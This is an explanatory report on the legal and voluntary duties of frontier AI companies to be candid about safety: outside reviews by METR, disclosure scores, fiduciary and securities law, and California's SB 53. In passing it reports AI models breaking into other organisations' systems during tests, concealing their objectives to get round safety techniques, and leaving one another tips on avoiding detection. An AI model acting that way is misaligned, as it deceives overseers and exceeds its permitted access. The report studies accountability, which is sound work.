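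Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic's revision of the policy broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. In October, Nathan Calvin, who also criticises OpenAI, included the revision in a list of Anthropic's failings. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a long reply from Dario Amodei, the chief executive. Amodei defended the revision as necessary for flexibility and pointed to sacrifices the company had made for safety, such as supporting California's AI law when regulation was unpopular. He also wrote that something would be wrong if a company of Anthropic's size did not face harsh criticism almost every day.

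GovAI's argument is sound if Anthropic really would have broken the old promise under pressure. A promise that everyone wrongly believes is worse than none, because governments may rely on it and fail to act. But openly withdrawing the promise does not compensate the people who had already relied on it, and it gives them a reason to doubt the new promises to publish. Outsiders therefore have more information about the danger but less assurance about what Anthropic will do when it grows.

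### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reasoning

METR has repeatedly agreed with Anthropic's conclusions but criticised the arguments for them. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of the February report in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the models. METR objected that the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

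METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It agreed because its own tests suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do such research, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating any important field since its release.

In October METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covers a chapter of the August report. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July. They thought so mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of the company's safeguards or its success in training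 the models to behave well.

This makes the agreement less reassuring than it sounds. Good training and close monitoring may keep the next model safe too, but safety that depends on a model being unable to do serious damage won't last as models improve, and Anthropic is trying to improve them quickly.

Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that its methods would detect a higher level of risk. If a dangerous model would have received the same low rating, the rating is little evidence of safety.

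The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. After reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold the examples, since details of what a monitor misses could help someone evade it, but the omission still gave readers too favourable a view. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but did neither. METR did not change any of its conclusions after the company's comments.

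In November METR examined the August report's other main claim about autonomous AI, that the risk from automated research was low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

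This time METR had extensive access to internal data, which it also used for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to protect confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR listed what it could and could not discuss, but found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they hid. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to weigh it, so other experts might have reached a different conclusion from it.

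| METR's work, 2026 | What METR could see | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| METR on Mythos 5.1, September | Benchmark scores, a questionnaire, one interview and ten working days with the model | It could edit the summary, which METR then approved. |
| Jurkovic and colleagues on misalignment, October | The internal risk report | It could veto or redact the review, but did neither. |
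| METR on the speed of AI research, November | A private risk report and extensive internal data | It could redact non-public information, and removed most of the most informative evidence. |

In these cases, the reviewers with the most access could publish the smallest share of what they saw. This may be unavoidable when the subject is how fast a company is advancing. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of an AI race, learning about a rival's capabilities can sometimes make everyone less careful, so Anthropic's reason for the redactions has some merit. The same reason would be much less convincing for hiding a flaw in a monitoring system, because rivals might have the same flaw and need to fix it.

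### What access is worth

Cotra, who helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, thinks reviewers should publish as much evidence as they can. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that the companies' safety claims are "far too high-level and imprecise" for anyone to verify or disprove. She thinks it is too early to talk about auditing those claims, and that outsiders should first produce more evidence by forming hypotheses about what could go wrong and testing them.

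Cotra gives three reasons for publishing it. Companies learn about each other's safety methods mainly from public documents, because sharing details privately with a competitor is legally and socially difficult. Scientists outside the industry could contribute, and they would gain less than company staff from moving fast. Readers could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to choose a lenient one. She accepts that complete openness is impossible and says her team did not publish the prompts or code from its Hugging Face investigation.

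Six weeks later, METR's November assessment of Anthropic failed her third test, though METR was not at fault. Readers couldn't examine most of the important evidence, so they had to trust METR's judgement.

The plan Amodei announced in September 2026 would give outside evaluators employee-like access to a company. They would check whether it kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished products. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks, and committed Anthropic to admitting them without waiting for its rivals. METR's October review began before the announcement and did not have this kind of access, but the November assessment came much closer to it.

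OpenAI had made a similar promise, according to the three safety researchers it dismissed in October, and was still finalising contracts with outside assessors late that month. Its review of the Hugging Face attack had already shown how much the terms of such contracts matter. Blumenthal asked whether METR and Redwood Research had access to all the prompts and the records of how the agents were run, for the whole period of the attack. He also asked how OpenAI had assessed design changes that let Astra do more of its thinking without writing it down. Safety researchers had warned that such changes could make a similar investigation harder in future, since an auditor can have every log and still learn little if the logs leave out the model's reasoning.

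In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers "No". He argues that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time, which a bank can't do to a regulator. He also doubts METR's independence. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would disqualify many of METR's staff.

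He is right that METR can't force Anthropic to do anything. The reviews are some evidence against the charge of leniency, since a reviewer anxious to please probably wouldn't have called a client's report "far from adequate". But METR endorsed the headline conclusion each time, which is the part most people hear. Anthropic's policy excludes reviewers who have a financial interest in the company, or whose staff on the review have family, romantic or household ties to its employees, but it doesn't exclude reviewers over friendships.

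Outside review can also improve what a company knows about itself. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems during security tests, which it had found by searching about 141,000 records of the models' work. In August, while collecting records to give METR, staff found a fourth incident, from January, in a set of records that the search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then searched about 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic had informed everyone affected.

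Anthropic's staff, not METR, found the missing incident, because they had to assemble the evidence for an outside reviewer. The company was less careful in a letter to Congress, which it later walked back. According to Calvin's list, it had called the break-ins "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" (the error that connected the models to the internet) rather than as evidence of misaligned goals. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled this better.

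Much of this evidence concerns Anthropic because it has invited so much scrutiny. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* presents a trial assessment of the danger from AI agents working inside AI companies. Google, Meta and OpenAI took part alongside Anthropic, but xAI did not.

### Scores for disclosure

Comparative scores cover more companies, though in less depth. In December 2025, Campos, Papadatos and two colleagues scored twelve companies' safety frameworks, which are their policies for managing catastrophic risks. They used 65 criteria based on risk management in older hazardous industries. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%, while transparency scores ranged from 10% to 75%, so a company can be fairly open about a weak framework.

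The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies on whether they disclose 100 kinds of information, including details of training data, computing power and how people use the models. In the December 2025 edition, the average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before, although the researchers had changed some of the questions and added companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. IBM's models are not among the most capable, so it has less dangerous information to protect, and its score is weak evidence of how frank its executives would be if it had more.

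The Future of Life Institute grades companies on safety more broadly. It gives a panel of experts the companies' published documents and questionnaire answers. In its index of December 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C, while xAI and Meta were in the D range. No company scored above a D on its plans for keeping control of AI that is smarter than people.

These scores push companies to publish more, and a very low one is informative because a company that discloses almost nothing can't be candid with the public. Differences between high scores are harder to interpret because a scorer can check whether a company describes its safeguards, but usually not whether they were switched on. Before April 2026, anyone grading Anthropic on its published protections against biological weapons would have given it credit for filters that were missing from millions of conversations.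 The company would have deserved a lower score at the time, and perhaps a higher one after it admitted the gap.

A scorer also can't easily see what a document leaves out. Anthropic's February report would have earned a point for publishing the results of a staff survey, even though the report had miscounted an answer. OpenAI could have earned one for its report on Hugging Face without mentioning the German wiki. To find such omissions, someone has to compare the published version with the company's own records. To judge how frank the executives were, they also need to know what the executives believed when they approved it.

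## Legal duties to tell the truth to boards, investors and the public

Courts can find out what executives believed when they approved a document, because a judge can order a company to hand over its emails and lawyers can question its staff under oath. But someone must first show that the executives had a legal duty to be truthful. Executives owe more candour to their directors than to investors, and until recently they owed the public very little.

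### Officers and directors

OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, so Delaware's judges decide what their leaders owe the board. An officer who knows something important to a decision before the board must tell the directors, even if they don't ask. In *City of Fort Myers General Employees' Pension Fund v. Haley* (2020), the chief executive of a consulting firm had negotiated a merger without telling his board about a proposal that could have multiplied his pay at the merged company. Delaware's supreme court let the shareholders' lawsuit go ahead without requiring them to show that he had lied.

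By the same reasoning, a chief executive who asks the directors to approve a new model should tell them if the main method of monitoring it is failing. The duty is less clear when the directors are not being asked to decide anything. Boards seldom sue a chief executive and are more likely to dismiss him, as OpenAI's directors did in 2023.

Directors have a duty to try to find out whether their company is obeying the law. *Caremark* (1996) concerned a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million after its employees broke the law. The judge wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings them this information. They breach this duty only if they make no real effort or knowingly ignore warnings, so shareholders who sue usually lose.

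The shareholders had more success in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Its managers had received reports of contamination for years, but the board had no food safety committee, no rule that managers must report such results to it, and no regular discussion of food safety. The company pointed out that government inspectors visited its factories, but Delaware's supreme court let the case proceed because food safety was "mission critical" and the board needed its own way of learning about problems.

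A frontier developer would struggle to argue that model safety matters less to its business than food safety did to the ice cream maker Blue Bell. But Delaware's courts apply directors' duty of oversight mainly to breaches of the law, and are reluctant to extend it to bad business risks. In 2009 they dismissed a claim that Citigroup's directors should have noticed how much the bank could lose on risky mortgages. Few laws used to forbid the release of a dangerous model, so a similar claim against an AI company's directors might have failed too. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, so directors now face a greater legal risk if they have no way of learning that their company is ignoring its framework.

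In 2023 a Delaware judge extended the duty of oversight to officers. McDonald's shareholders had accused the company's head of human resources of ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment. The judge ruled that officers must also gather information and report warning signs upwards, usually only within their own area of responsibility. The case never reached trial, but under the ruling a head of safety at an AI company who learns that a safeguard is switched off would have to tell the chief executive or the board. A finance chief would not have to look for such faults, but might have to report a glaring one.

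Shareholders can check what a board was told by using their right to inspect company records, which is how Blue Bell's shareholders obtained its minutes. In 2025 Delaware limited this right mostly to formal records such as minutes and board papers, so shareholders cannot get most emails. Directors may be worse off if they keep minutes short to reveal less. Blue Bell's minutes barely mentioned food safety, and the court inferred that the directors had barely discussed it.

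### Half-truths and stale warnings

Securities law now applies in full to most frontier developers. Alphabet and Meta have been publicly traded for years. SpaceX, which owns xAI, went public in June 2026, and Anthropic followed in November, raising a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. OpenAI is still privately held, but the ban on securities fraud also covers private share sales.

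That ban covers false statements and half-truths, meaning statements that mislead by leaving something out, but not pure silence. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court explained the difference by comparing a child who says nothing about having eaten a whole cake with one who admits only to having had dessert. Similarly, a company tells a half-truth if it praises its monitoring and leaves out the failures, but not if it says nothing about its monitoring.

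The false or missing fact must also be material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. For events that may never happen, courts weigh the probability against the size of the effect. AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) reports that the offering valued the company at $1.5 trillion. A 1% chance of an accident that destroyed the company would therefore be an expected loss of about $15 billion for shareholders, which is clearly material. At Alphabet or Meta, which earn most of their money from advertising, the same accident might destroy a smaller share of the company's value, so the law may require less disclosure about an equally dangerous model.

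Companies can also mislead investors by warning that something might happen when it already has. In 2018 Google discovered that a bug in its social network had exposed users' private data. An internal memo warned that disclosure would attract regulators. Alphabet, Google's parent, did not disclose the bug and told investors in its next quarterly reports that its risks had not materially changed. In 2021 a federal appeals court in California let investors sue over this, even though Google had already fixed the bug, and Alphabet later paid $350 million to settle. The same court ruled similarly against Facebook, which had described misuse of users' data as a possibility after a political consultancy had already misused it. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal but dismissed it in 2024 without deciding the question.

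Katten's *Recent cases clarify when risk disclosures trigger liability* quotes a federal judge who said in 2024 that successful fraud claims based on the wording of a risk warning are "relatively uncommon". He was hearing a government lawsuit against SolarWinds, a software company that Russian hackers had broken into. He rejected the claims about its risk warnings but let the government pursue one about a website statement on its security practices. The government dropped the case in 2025, but the ruling suggests that a listed AI company could be liable for what it publishes in a system card or a blog post as well as for what it files with regulators.

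The rules are strictest for the document a company files when it first sells shares. HUB International's *IPO litigation risk* (2026) explains that if this document is misleading, buyers don't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them. They can also sue if it omits facts that the rules required the company to include. However, they can recover only what they lost on the shares. Someone who bought Anthropic's shares at $83 could claim at most $33 per share if the price fell to $50, and nothing if it rose.

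### Anthropic's warnings

These rules help explain the wording of Anthropic's prospectus, which Nolan (2026) quotes in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Anthropic admits that some people "within our organization" share the fear of existential risk, which is more than companies usually tell investors about their staff's views. It also warns that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident.

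Some of the warnings describe things that have already happened. Anthropic states as a fact that its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, but writes that its ability to measure how well its models are aligned "may decline as a result". The word "may" is accurate if the company only expected a decline, but if it already had evidence of one, the wording would raise the same problem as Alphabet's reports did. An outsider can't tell which is true without seeing the internal measurements.

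*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a week after the first filing, Anthropic added another warning that its internal estimates suggested it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Disclosing this before the sale was useful, because Anthropic's safety policy treats that level of progress as a serious threshold. But METR thought that Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. If Anthropic's executives privately agreed with METR, they were describing a past event as a future one. If they honestly read the evidence differently, they were giving an opinion, which is much harder to challenge in court.

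In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the company played down the danger. He complains that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treats most alignment problems as ordinary ones. He also finds that Anthropic's business plan depends on AI that improves itself, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without such AI. An investor would want to know that, and so would a legislator deciding how far to rely on the company's restraint.

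Anthropic's 69,800 words of warnings are more than four times Meta's 15,600, but a chart that Mills published also shows about 50,400 for Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers and has no reason to warn of human extinction. Lawyers add warnings because each one may defeat a future lawsuit. Nobody would survive to sue if the worst of Anthropic's warnings came true, so liability mostly encourages accuracy about smaller accidents.

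OpenAI confidentially submitted a draft of its own filing in June 2026 and said it had not decided when to sell shares (闫, 2026, *OpenAI confidentially files for potential IPO*). Officials can comment on such a draft in private, but the company must publish it at least 15 days before it starts promoting the shares to investors. OpenAI's chief scientist has already admitted in an essay that the company's main monitoring method is becoming less reliable. A prospectus that warned only that monitoring "could become less effective" would therefore be a clear example of a stale warning, although OpenAI could argue that investors had been able to read the essay.

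### Shareholders who want to know more

Anthropic's new shareholders can't use their votes to force it to disclose more. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters. The founders could defeat a proposal to publish internal safety reviews even if every other shareholder voted for it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust fills a majority of board seats, and ordinary shareholders have no vote on those seats. Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

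Anyone who wants more disclosure must therefore persuade the trustees or the founders. The trustees might be receptive, because they hold no shares that could lose value after a damaging disclosure. The arrangement also protects frank founders, since shareholders can't remove them for publishing bad news that lowers the share price.

Shareholders can still sue if they think the directors have struck the wrong balance between profit and the company's public purpose. In Delaware only shareholders can bring this claim, so people harmed by a model cannot bring it unless they also own enough shares. At a listed company, that means 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the offering price, $2 million would have bought about 24,000 of Anthropic's shares. Campaigners could afford that, but judges give directors a lot of freedom in how they strike the balance.

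### California's ban on misleading statements

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, comes closest in American law to a duty of candour for AI companies. It forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. A catastrophic risk is roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The ban doesn't apply to statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

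Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any major change within 30 days. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of how they assessed its catastrophic risks and how far outsiders were involved. They must send the state's emergency office summaries of the risks from models they use internally. They can redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe what they removed and keep the full version for five years.

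The good-faith exception would probably have protected Anthropic over the missing biological weapons filters, since apparently nobody there knew about the gap. The company might still have broken the separate duty to follow its framework, if the framework covered the conversations that lacked those filters.

The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was almost $17 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes, so the publicity would probably hurt the company more than the fine.

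No court appears to have ruled on the ban yet. The first public accusation under the law came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had released a coding model without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were not needed in this case. Because each developer writes the framework that the state enforces, it has an incentive to promise less or write more vaguely to reduce its legal risk. Anthropic loosened its own policy the same month, though it gave other reasons.

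### Incidents that may not count

SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury, so the attack on Hugging Face would not qualify on that ground. A model deceiving its developer also counts if it does so to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI's models were taking a hacking test, and some of them left one another tips on avoiding detection, so lawyers could argue either way about whether this second ground applies. Reports to the office are exempt from the state's public records law, so outsiders can't check whether OpenAI filed one.

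New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's rules set different deadlines and penalties.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Who receives the report | The emergency services office | A new office in the financial regulator | The European Commission's AI Office |
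| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but a company that signs and follows it can more easily show that it complies with the AI Act, which is binding. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Signatories give the AI Office a detailed report on each of their most capable models, but may have to publish only a summary.

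The Commission can also fine a company that answers a formal request with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. This includes a company that says nothing false but leaves out the worst part, although American law rarely covers such omissions.

None of these regulators can easily tell whether a developer's account of itself is complete. In 2026, legislators in California and Illinois considered bills on outside safety audits that address this weakness, and OpenAI supported some of the bills. For these audits to work, auditors would need to report omissions to someone other than the company, and the state would have to stop developers from seeking out lenient auditors.

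### Employees who report a danger

SB 53 bars developers from punishing safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law, and bans contracts that would prevent such reports. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and inform their officers and directors every quarter. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

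The protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents, and only when they report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone at the company with power over them or power to investigate. It does not cover disclosures to reporters or to outside evaluators such as METR. The law would therefore probably not have covered anything told to METR by the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, even if it concerned a catastrophic risk. The law gives staff much of the protection for internal reporting that the "right to warn" letter asked for, but not the right to go public when the company ignores them.

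Federal securities law protects employees of listed companies, whatever their job, from retaliation for reporting suspected fraud on shareholders to their supervisors or the government. Anthropic's staff have been covered since November. An engineer there who believes that a risk warning is out of date could report it as a securities problem and would be protected even if the danger was not yet catastrophic. An OpenAI employee who took the same complaint only to a manager would have less protection. In Europe, the general whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

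### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, can demand documents that journalists and legislators can only ask for. It opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over the summer. Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, connects the investigation with security incidents that the companies had not previously disclosed. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026) says the FTC sent demands of more than 50 pages each on 14 October, seeking records of incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The agency also planned to question executives and send demands to other AI organisations. These details come from one unnamed source. Stanciuc (2026), in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*,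 reports that OpenAI promised to "engage constructively".

The FTC has not said that either company broke the law. To prove deception, it would have to show that a claim or omission was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. A false promise about privacy fits that test more easily than a misleading statement about whether a model might one day escape human control, because few people choose a chatbot on that basis. A company's first deception usually leads to an order to stop, with fines only if the company disobeys.

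The FTC's demands for information may matter more than any penalty, though the agency may never publish what it learns. Knowingly giving a federal agency false information is a crime, so the companies have to be more careful with the FTC than they were with legislators. The same law covers statements to Congress only in limited circumstances, such as a committee investigation. It probably didn't cover OpenAI's reply to the two representatives who wrote to the company in August, even if that reply deliberately left out the German wiki.

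### Opinions and disagreements

The law is weakest on the subjects where candour would often be most useful. Most claims about AI safety are opinions, such as "we believe the risk is low". In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an honest opinion can mislead investors if the speaker omits important facts about its basis. A company that called its conduct lawful without consulting a lawyer could be liable. But the Court added that a company need not mention one junior lawyer's doubts if six senior colleagues approved.

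An AI company could rely on that example when one junior researcher opposes a release. Its defence would be weaker if its head of safety and half the team had objected. A lawyer can offer little certainty about cases in between, and the safest advice is to leave out the opinion or make it too vague to be wrong. Courts generally dismiss phrases like "we take safety seriously" as sales talk that no investor relies on. A plaintiff can test a precise estimate, so companies can have a legal reason to prefer the vague caveats that reduced trust most in the experiments.

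If lawyers direct an internal investigation in order to give legal advice, the company can usually keep its communications with them secret. That may encourage staff to speak honestly to the lawyers, but it also lets executives learn about a problem without creating a document that outsiders can obtain.

American law also gives victims of an AI incident no right to an explanation comparable to that of English hospital patients. When hackers steal personal data, state laws generally require the organisation that held it to inform the people affected. If a developer's model breaks into another company's system during a test, that duty falls on the other company. The developer may have to tell a regulator if the incident is serious enough, and its investors if the cost is material. But neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires it to tell the victim, or to disclose any objections its safety staff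 had made to the test.
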